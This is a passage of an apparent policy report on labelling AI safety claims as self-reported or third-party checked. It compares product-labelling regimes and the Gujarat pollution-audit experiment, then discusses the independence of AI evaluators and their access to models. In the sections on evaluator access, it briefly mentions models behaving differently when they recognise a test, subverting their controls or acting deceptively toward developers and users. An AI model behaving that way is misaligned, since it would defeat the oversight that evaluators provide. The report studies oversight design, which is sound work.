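### The CE mark with and without a number

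Many products sold in the EU, from toys to medical devices, must carry a CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets EU requirements. For riskier products, the manufacturer first needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government. Some CE marks are followed by a notified body's four-digit number, which anyone can look up in a public database.

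On protective equipment, the mark includes a number only when a notified body oversees production as well as examining the design, as it must for the filtering masks that protect workers from hazardous dust. A missing number therefore doesn't mean there was no outside check. Manufacturers of cycle helmets must have a notified body examine the design, but they print the mark without a number, just as manufacturers of ordinary sunglasses do after assessing their own products.

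Because the system has only two symbols for three kinds of checking, the sunglasses and the helmet carry the same mark, even though an outsider has examined only the helmet. The helmet's declaration of conformity, a separate document, names the notified body, but few cyclists will read it. The EU has nevertheless kept the system for decades, perhaps because the mark is mainly for border officials and market inspectors, who know how to obtain the documents behind it.

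### Singapore's asterisks

In Singapore, smart devices such as cameras and door locks can earn a label that shows shoppers one to four asterisks for protection against hackers. Under the rules in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025), Levels 1 and 2 rest "solely" on the manufacturer's declaration. At Level 1, the manufacturer declares that the device has no universal default password, that the company will keep the software updated, and that people can report vulnerabilities. Level 2 adds the remaining mandatory requirements of an international standard.

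Testing starts at Level 3, where a laboratory runs automated tools on the device's software to look for common programming errors, known vulnerabilities and malware. The rules allow around three to five working days for the tests and report. At Level 4, the laboratory also tries to break into the device.

The lower levels now involve a laboratory too. The agency's *CLS(IoT) Updates* announced that from April 2025 an approved laboratory would have to review the declaration before the manufacturer could apply. The manufacturer supplies evidence such as screenshots and process charts, and the laboratory gives a verdict, with reasons, on each requirement without testing the device. The agency then reviews the file and decides whether to award the label.

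If an outsider reviewed the evidence for an AI safety claim in this way, the claim would count as third-party checked. The agency still describes the device as relying on the manufacturer's word. Either description is defensible, but a note such as "a laboratory read the manufacturer's documents" would be clearer.

Singapore's label shows the asterisks and a registration number, and buyers have to look up the rest. The agency's *CLS(IoT) for Consumers* mentions approved outside laboratories at Levels 3 and 4, but describes a Level 1 product only as one that "has met basic security requirements", which a shopper could reasonably mistake for a test result.

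The asterisks also combine two scales, one for security requirements and one for how they are checked. Level 2 adds requirements to Level 1 but uses the same method of checking, while Level 3 adds both further requirements and a laboratory test. A single score for AI models would have the same problem if it covered both how safe a model is and how thoroughly somebody checked it. A dangerous model with an excellent outside evaluation might then get the same score as a harmless model with no outside evaluation.

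The scheme has nonetheless attracted manufacturers. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information reported in *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026) that 870 products had the label by mid-February 2026. Cost may be part of the reason, since the application fee rises from 57 Singapore dollars at Level 1 to 2,347 at Level 4. In slides for a workshop at the American standards institute NIST, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore called its combination of declarations and tests flexible and cost-effective.

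The label is voluntary except for home routers, which must reach Level 1. The ministry considers that level inadequate against attacks on weak encryption or login systems and expects to require Level 2 by the end of 2027. Level 2 adds requirements but, like Level 1, does not include a laboratory test.

Other countries recognise Singapore's label, which requires officials to decide which of their grades are equivalent. South Korea's scheme has three levels, all with laboratory testing, and Singapore treats the middle one as meeting its own Level 3. It treats German labels as meeting Level 2. The agency's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* does not allow companies to chain these arrangements, so a manufacturer that gets a Singapore label based on a Finnish one cannot then use it to get a German one. AI evaluators in different countries could similarly recognise each other's work if their grades referred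 to comparable checks.

### The petrol-powered alarm clock

ENERGY STAR is a voluntary US government label for products that use less energy than similar ones. Until 2010, most manufacturers earned it by submitting their own figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, showed in *Energy Star Program* (2010) how this system could fail. GAO invented four companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became ENERGY STAR partners within two weeks. They then submitted 20 products that did not exist.

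The programme approved 15 of them. One was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the product description, because the automated system flagged only implausible efficiency figures. The programme also approved a "room air cleaner" whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. It approved a computer monitor in less than 30 minutes. When officials queried a dehumidifier that seemed too efficient, they accepted an email confirming the figure.

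The most useful results for AI labelling concern the four products that needed some outside verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after they contacted the testing organisation and learned that it had never tested the fan. They rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner had to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but GAO left the laboratory's file number blank. Officials asked whether the product met the standard and approved it after GAO replied by email that it did. GAO sent false results from an invented laboratory for a string of decorative lights, and had received no answer when the investigation ended.

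Four products are too few to estimate how often outside checks work. Still, one important difference is that somebody contacted the supposed checker about the fan but not the air cleaner. Similarly, naming an AI model's outside evaluator would help little if nobody asked the evaluator to confirm the work.

GAO did not examine the programme's checks on products already on sale, so its investigation does not show how many real ENERGY STAR products were inefficient. Manufacturers sometimes tested their rivals' appliances and reported bad ones. After competitors complained, the Department of Energy agreed with LG in 2008 on how to test certain refrigerators, and it later ordered the company to remove the label from some models. However, such complaints arrive only after people have bought the product.

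From 2011, ENERGY STAR required tests in recognised laboratories and approval by an outside certification body before a product could carry the label. The certifiers also retest a sample of products each year. GAO records that the Environmental Protection Agency had planned independent testing for most product categories in December 2009, before GAO's embarrassing report. The report may have sped up the overhaul, which Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* presents as a response to it.

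The reform changed the requirements for the label but did not add a second grade, so shoppers could never tell from the label whether anyone had checked the manufacturer's figures. Even so, two of the fake companies had received enquiries from real businesses that wanted to buy their products, which suggests that people can trust a label well before that trust is justified.

### A ban on home-made green labels

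Directive (EU) 2024/825 is stricter about sustainability labels, which are voluntary marks that promote a product or business for its environmental or social qualities. Since 27 September 2026, traders have been allowed to display one only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The ban on other sustainability labels is on the blacklist in Directive 2005/29/EC, the law that also requires traders to say whether reviews are checked.

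The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains the conditions a labelling scheme must meet. The scheme's requirements must be public, and it must be open on fair terms to every trader willing and able to comply. An independent body must monitor compliance. A supermarket may own a scheme and put the label on its own products, but the monitor must be a separate legal entity from both the scheme's owner and the trader. Existing labels that did not meet these conditions had no transition period.

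Suppose a shampoo company puts its own green leaf mark, labelled "Planet Promise", on its bottles. A duty to disclose would let the company keep the leaf if it added "we award this mark ourselves", but the ban requires it to remove the leaf even with that notice. The ban in effect rests on the assumption that a quality mark misleads people even when small print beside it says that nobody independent backs it.

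The ban covers marks, so traders can still make many unchecked claims in words. The company may still print that all the energy used to produce its packaging comes from renewable sources, if it has evidence and does not mislead. It does not have to add that no outsider has checked the evidence. The rule is stricter for vaguer terms such as "eco-friendly". The trader must either explain the claim clearly and prominently on the same medium, such as the packaging or the web page, or be able to show officially recognised excellent performance, for instance through the EU Ecolabel.

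Rules on advertising future environmental performance come closest to requiring a status label. A company that makes such a claim must publish a detailed plan, and an independent expert must regularly verify the plan and make the findings available to consumers. These rules go beyond disclosure, since a company cannot comply by admitting that it has no expert.

An AI version of the ban would stop developers from awarding their own models a "certified safe" label. It would not cover ordinary test results, which make up much of a system card, so readers would still have to guess which results somebody had checked. A duty to disclose would cover those results, but it would allow a self-awarded label as long as the developer disclosed that it was self-awarded. The two rules address different problems, so lawmakers could adopt both. The ban has applied for little more than two months, so it is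 not yet clear how well it works.

### Separate badges for research

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society and publisher in computer science, uses badges to show what has been verified about a paper's experiments. It has separate badges, rather than a single scale, for whether the code and data are available, whether they work, and whether anyone else has obtained the results.

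The "Artifacts Available" badge means that the authors have put their materials in a permanent public archive. SPLASH, a programming conference, awards it without evaluating the materials. For "Artifacts Evaluated", reviewers examine the materials. The lower of its two levels, "Functional", requires them to be documented, complete and in working order, according to sysartifacts' *Badges*, a guide for computer systems research. Neither badge shows that the paper's results are right, which a third group of badges covers.

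ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when another team obtains it with the authors' own materials, and "replicated" when another team obtains it with materials it developed independently. For an AI model, replication would mean that a second laboratory wrote its own test of the same ability. A new test might reveal a flaw in the developer's questions that rerunning them would not, although a different score would be harder to interpret.

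ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match other sciences, and began printing a version number on each badge so that readers could tell which definition applied. AI labels would need something similar if the meaning of "independently reproduced" changed after developers began using it.

The strongest badges take a lot of work to award. cTuning, which helps conferences evaluate research materials, told reviewers for a 2023 conference that they might not be able to give every paper the "reproduced" badge, because repeating an experiment such as training a deep-learning model can take weeks or months. The yearly workshop on ns-3, a network simulator, reviews papers only for the "available" badge. SPLASH's *Call for Artifacts* for 2026 excludes proofs written on paper, because its committee lacks the time and expertise to review them carefully.

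Conferences still use the badges, which appear on a paper's first page, where readers will notice them. A paper without a badge carries no notice in its place, so readers can't tell whether its authors were refused one, never applied, or submitted to a conference that didn't offer any. A "self-reported" label would avoid the ambiguity that optional badges leave.

### The regimes side by side

Outside these fields, some products must carry a statement that a claim is unchecked, for example American dietary supplements that advertise certain health benefits. Among the regimes here, only accounting and the former GRI marks required anything similar.

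| Regime | Number of grades | Who checks | Must the unchecked state be stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Three (compilation, review, audit), plus a notice on accounts that an accountant only prepares | Outside accountant | Often: "no assurance is provided" on prepared accounts in the US, and a statement in EU half-yearly reports without an audit or review |
| GRI marks, now dropped | Three | The company, an outside firm or GRI | Yes, as "self-declared" |
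| CE mark | Two visible forms, with or without a number | The manufacturer, joined by a notified body for riskier products | No |
| Singapore's cybersecurity label | Four | A laboratory and the agency review documents at every level; the laboratory also tests at Levels 3 and 4 | No |
| ENERGY STAR | One | Mostly the manufacturer until 2010; outside laboratories and certifiers from 2011 | No |
| Directive (EU) 2024/825 | One (the label is lawful or banned) | An independent monitor, unless a public authority established the label | No, because a label without such backing is banned |
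| ACM badges | Five, in three separate groups | Nobody need evaluate "available" materials; reviewers examine "evaluated" ones; another team obtains the results again | No |

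## How the checker's independence and access determine what the label means

Two AI safety claims can both carry the label "third-party checked" and deserve very different amounts of trust. What matters is how often the checker would pass a claim that was unsound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference this makes:

probability that a passed claim is sound = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × u)

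Here p is the share of claims that are sound, s is the share of sound claims that the checker passes, and u is the share of unsound claims that it passes.

Suppose developers make 200 claims, half of them sound. A strict checker passes 90 per cent of the sound claims and 10 per cent of the unsound ones, so 90 sound claims and 10 unsound ones get the label. The probability that a labelled claim is sound is 0.90. A lenient checker also passes 90 sound claims but passes 60 unsound ones too, so the probability falls to 90 out of 150, or 0.60. The lenient checker's label adds very little, because a reader could have assumed 0.50 without any check.

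An unsound claim can get through because the checker misses the problem or finds it and doesn't report it. If a checker finds the problem in a share d of unsound claims and reports a share r of the problems it finds, the share of unsound claims that get through is u = 1 − d × r. A checker that finds 80 per cent of problems but reports only half of them has a u of 0.60. So does a checker that reports every problem it finds but finds only 40 per cent of them because the developer showed it too little. Independence mainly affects reporting and access mainly affects finding, so even a perfect score on one cannot make up for a poor score on the other.

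Nobody appears to have measured these shares for AI evaluators. Researchers have come close for pollution auditors.

### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the environmental regulator a yearly audit. An auditor, normally hired and paid by the factory, visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and writes a report. As a safeguard, the regulator certifies audit teams, recertifies them every two years and can strike off any that file false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

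Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a two-year reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
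- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

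Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with repeat readings. For particulates (dust and soot) from boilers, the ordinary auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, most of them barely. The repeat readings showed that 59 per cent were over it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely indicated compliance. The reform cut that figure by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent.

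These results are very close to those of the strict and lenient checkers in the example. If the repeat readings were correct and auditors never reported a compliant reading as a breach, ordinary auditors passed about 65 per cent of the readings that broke the limit, and about 66 per cent of the readings they passed were actually compliant. Under the reform, auditors passed about 14 per cent of the readings that broke the limit, and about 92 per cent of the readings they passed were actually compliant. These figures are rough because they are calculated from published averages and pollution varies between visits.

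Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system than at the others, so the improvement did not come from more honest auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished breaches. It rarely punished small ones severely,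 but a reading more than ten times the limit led to a closure warning or a disconnected power supply over 70 per cent of the time.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show the effect of each one alone. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump elsewhere, which is some separate evidence for the bonus. The evidence for the repeat visits is more tentative. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system if they had recently had a surprise visit at one.

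The case for random assignment and central payment rests only on argument, though the argument is good. An auditor could take a higher fee and still not do the work. With repeat checks alone, the auditor would still want to please a client who might rehire it. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the measurements. Citing Gujarat as proof that central payment works therefore overstates the evidence.

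### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

AI evaluation in late 2026 looks more like Gujarat's ordinary system than the reformed one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer agrees to one or commissions and pays for it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to their funders and found that some outside evaluators receive money from developers they help evaluate.

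*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. It can afford to refuse their money, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still needs developers to give it access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that it had offered a "silent exit option", apparently a way for companies to withdraw without publicity. It challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim may simply be good practice. Still, an evaluator that depends on developers for access has a reason to avoid offending them, even if it never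 takes their money.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, a frontier developer should not own or govern its evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

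The independence of Goodfire, one of four evaluators that OpenAI chose in November 2026, is harder to judge. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this seems a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but a reader of a safety claim would want to know about both the offer and the contract.

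Personal ties are harder to regulate than money. METR looked into an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and Curi reported that a lead outside investigator is married to a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that the board member joined after the investigation ended. AI companies say that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to this work. Both may be true, but Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and developers may as a result share the same assumptions about which risks matter. Assigning evaluators at random would not help much if all the available evaluators thought alike.

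### What evaluators see and for how long

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test can miss harm that a model does inside the company months earlier, and it reveals little about the company's monitoring. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from more of it, but others have found similar problems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

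In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Both pledges went further than earlier practice. Developers also signed a White House accord on outside auditors. The first arrangements differ considerably.

Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started with "employee-like" access. The EconoTimes article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

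OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and described a narrower task for each evaluator. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and will see intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

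OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the pilot and calls the partners credible. The EconoTimes article *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports Apollo as saying that OpenAI narrowed the work, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users.

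Even full access does not guarantee useful evidence. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) raises the question of how to make sure that access produces useful results. An evaluator could spend four months in a developer's offices, read everything and still find no evidence for or against a particular claim in the system card. Evaluation methods are also immature. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the state of the science. The head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how much a model's responses vary from prompt to prompt.

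One remedy is to start from the claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this design and covers four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. This approach suits verification labels because each result belongs beside the sentence it checks. "METR had access to our systems" describes METR's working conditions, and a developer should not be able to use it to label a claim about anything else.

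### What evaluators may publish, and why developers hold things back

Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, including the questions it could not answer. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter for problems that employees tell Apollo about, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

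That last right keeps a refusal from going unnoticed, but it doesn't supply the missing fact. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm three statements still doesn't know whether they were trivial or alarming.

Developers have serious reasons for such limits. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Giving outsiders copies of secrets also creates more places to steal them from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show the risk is realistic.

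The usual reply is that these reasons justify controlling what evaluators do with information, not withholding it from them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest security checks on evaluators, binding confidentiality agreements and controlled environments that limit copying. An evaluator that mishandled secrets could lose its licence and face legal action. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that evaluators need protection too. A developer that sees the test questions in advance could train its model on them, which would ruin the test.

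Readers can also get some reassurance about evidence they cannot see. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and publicly reviewed the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. This kind of review works only if readers trust METR, but it seems a good compromise for information that really is dangerous. It is less convincing for commercial secrets, where the public has only the developer's word that disclosure would do harm.

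### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. AI developers rarely face anything comparable. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard, November 2026) examined what happened after outside evaluations. It covered 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

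Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 per cent, the study found no specific and proportionate public response by the company. It also found that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in policy to some extent, with binding action in only one case.

The 86 per cent figure is the share of serious findings that received no documented public response. To count as responding, a company had to publicly document a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded. Companies have obvious reasons to fix things quietly, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower, but nobody outside can tell how much lower. The lack of a public response is still a problem for readers of labels, because they can't tell from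 "third-party checked" whether a flaw the evaluator found has been fixed.

### Licensed verification bodies

Several American legislatures want to solve part of this problem by licensing evaluators, often called "independent verification organizations". California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to use them. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five such bodies. As an incentive, developers that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require a licensed body to assess the largest developers every six months.

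A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators and those with obvious conflicts of interest, but Gujarat is a reason not to expect much more from it. The auditors who reported false readings there were all certified and risked losing that status, yet they lacked a reason to tell the regulator the truth when a paying client preferred a different reading.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a design that comes much closer to the Gujarat reform. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. They cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's surprise visits, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block its use.

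Their plan for access is more detailed than anything in the current pilots. An evaluator would list the evidence it needs before starting, and the licensing body would decide whether the request was proportionate. If the developer objected, it would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator would disclose any remaining gaps and could return "insufficient evidence", so a developer could not get a pass by withholding records. The developer and the licensing body would see the full report, while the public would get a statement of the evaluation's result, scope and limitations.

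Some of the researchers behind the proposal work for evaluation organisations, which might gain from compulsory fees. No one has tried the full design on AI developers, and the Gujarat accuracy bonus would be especially hard to copy. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but if two competent teams disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, there is no agreed measurement to show which is right.

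Assigning evaluators is also harder when there are few of them and each developer's systems take months to learn. Duflo and colleagues anticipated that financial auditors would need time to understand a client's books, and suggested assignments longer than a year. For AI, that would mean placements several times as long as Apollo's four months at OpenAI, with someone other than OpenAI deciding when they end.

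## How readers interpret verification labels

A verification label on an AI safety claim only helps readers who notice it, understand it, and let it affect what they believe and choose. Each step reduces the number of readers it helps. Suppose half of readers notice the words "self-reported" beside a claim, and a quarter of those know what the words imply. Only one reader in eight could then respond as a regulator intended, and some of those would not change their beliefs or choices.

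The evidence on these steps comes from other fields, mainly news, science publishing, food supplements and online shopping. Some recent experiments involve AI, but they tested labels on AI-generated text and images, not on developers' claims about their models. The results are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistakes readers make than to how often readers would make them with a system card.

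### A disclaimer that people overlook

American dietary supplements carry the closest existing equivalent to a compulsory "self-reported" label. A manufacturer that advertises certain effects on the body must add the sentence "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration." That agency (the FDA) is the federal regulator for food and medicines.

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital pooled studies of how consumers react to disclaimers saying that the FDA has not evaluated a supplement, and published the results in *Health Affairs*. *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, in Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter, reports that people either did not notice the disclaimer or said it did not change their view of the product. Random tests of products with and without the disclaimer found little difference in what people thought of them. Many people still believed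 that the FDA had evaluated the product after seeing the disclaimer. MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing, adds that many consumers dismissed it as "a mandatory statement of liability protection".

This is discouraging because the wording is already about as plain as a legal notice can be. Larger type might help people who missed the notice but would do little for those who saw it and took it for legal boilerplate. They had some reason to think so, since the same sentence appears on many bottles and does not help anyone choose between them.

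Verification labels could be more informative if they varied from claim to claim. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and attributed them either to a human or to AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles, which suggests that variety matters. If nearly every claim in a system card were labeled "self-reported", readers might learn to skip the label, as supplement buyers skip the disclaimer.

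### What readers think the words mean

Scientists often post papers online as preprints before peer review, the process in which other experts assess a paper for a journal. News stories sometimes mention that a study is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed yet, which amounts to a verification label.

Chelsea Ratcliff, Alice Fleerackers and others tested whether a notice that research is a preprint affects readers. Lab Manager's *People Don’t Know What a Preprint Is. Here’s Why That Matters* reports that people rated the research as equally certain with and without the notice. When asked what "preprint" meant, 75 per cent gave a definition that showed they did not really understand the term. Fleerackers said in the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint* that even adding a brief definition "doesn't seem to move the needle".

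A PLOS blog post on the research describes some people who assumed a preprint was a journal article that had not yet appeared in print, and so took it to be "complete and credible" information. To them, the label would have sounded like a recommendation rather than a caution. "Self-reported" carries a similar risk because people also use it for companies that admit a breach before they are caught. A reader who thinks of that meaning could take the label as a sign of candour.

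*Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) reports five studies of non-scientists in Germany and the United States. According to the German science news service idw, participants who received no explanation judged preprints and peer-reviewed articles equally credible. Those who first read a brief explanation of the difference became more wary of preprints.

It is unclear why a short explanation worked here and a short definition failed in the American research. One plausible reason is that Wingen and colleagues' participants read the explanation first and on its own, while readers of a news story come across the definition in the middle of the news. The content may also matter. "Not peer reviewed" warns only readers who know what peer review is for, and the PLOS post attributes the limited effect of short explanations to poor public understanding of peer review. The Publication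 Plan's *What do the public think of preprints* (2025) describes one study in which the general public's understanding improved little, while students, who presumably knew more about peer review to begin with, became better at defining the term.

An AI label would need the same kind of background. A reader who has never wondered whether companies test their own models will not see why "self-reported" is a limitation, and defining it as "based on the developer's own evaluations" would not tell them why. Explaining what can go wrong, such as the developer leaving out bad results, would probably help more.

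None of these experiments used the accounting terms "limited assurance" and "reasonable assurance", but ordinary shareholders would probably struggle with them too. Both phrases indicate that someone checked the accounts, but neither makes clear which grade is higher. "Reasonable" is the stronger grade, although it can sound lukewarm in everyday English. The CE mark gives shoppers even less information. If people believe that a regulator has evaluated a pill despite a disclaimer on the label, they could easily assume that a CE mark on sunglasses, which carry no such disclaimer, means an outside body has approved their safety. These are inferences from other labels, so they deserve less weight than direct tests of the terms would.

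### How much a label changes belief

The FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* judged disclaimers about weak evidence by whether people rated the evidence for a claim significantly lower with the disclaimer than without it. The preprint notice in news stories failed a similar test, while the explanation by Wingen and colleagues passed one.

The standard does not fully apply to a "self-reported" label, because the right response depends on what the reader assumed beforehand. In the earlier example of the strict checker, a reader who had wrongly assumed that a claim had passed should drop from 90 per cent confidence to 50 on seeing "self-reported". A reader who already assumed that nobody had checked the claim should not change their confidence. If an experiment finds no average effect, readers may have ignored the label or may not have needed it. For supplements, it is more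 likely that they ignored it, given how many people believed the FDA had evaluated the product. For AI claims, researchers would first have to ask readers what they assume when there is no label.

Labels can change beliefs when the wording is blunt. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) showed nine political headlines, six of them false, to Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The 2,994 participants were younger and more Democratic than the US population. Without any warning, they rated false headlines as somewhat or very accurate in 29 per cent of responses. The share fell to 19 per cent with the tag "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact", and to 16 per cent with the tag "Rated false" by the same two fact-checkers.

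"Self-reported" is vaguer than either tag because it leaves readers to decide how much to doubt the claim. It should also have a smaller effect, since an unchecked claim may well be true. But the comparison suggests that the label "nobody outside the company has checked this" would affect readers more than a term they have to interpret.

Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one that Facebook had shown its users. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on a four-point scale, and belief in true headlines by 0.12. People became slightly more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A banner warning that companies may exaggerate, placed at the top of a system card, could have the same effect and would be unfair to a developer whose claims were sound.

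Warning labels can work even on readers who distrust fact-checkers. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. MIT Sloan reports that labels reduced belief in false headlines and willingness to share them even among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least, although the effect was somewhat smaller for them.

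It is less clear whether the public cares who did the checking. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) notes that people may judge information by whether they trust its source instead of weighing the information itself. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that corrections by experts have larger effects when researchers compare across studies. But experiments that change only the corrector's name tend to find that the content matters more than the source. In one, the World Health Organization and anonymous Facebook users were about equally persuasive. Naming an AI model's outside evaluator may therefore have little effect on most readers, though it is useful to someone who intends to contact the evaluator.

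### When only some claims have a label

A label can also affect how readers judge claims that do not carry it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unlabeled ones more.

This can be a perfectly rational response. Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines and expects half to be true. Fact-checkers examine half of the headlines, chosen at random, and put a warning on every false one they find. They flag 25 false headlines, which leaves 50 true ones and 25 false ones without a warning. The probability that an unlabelled headline is true has risen from 0.50 to 50 out of 75, or 0.67. In general, if p is the share of headlines that are true and c is the share that fact-checkers examine, then, provided they make no mistakes:

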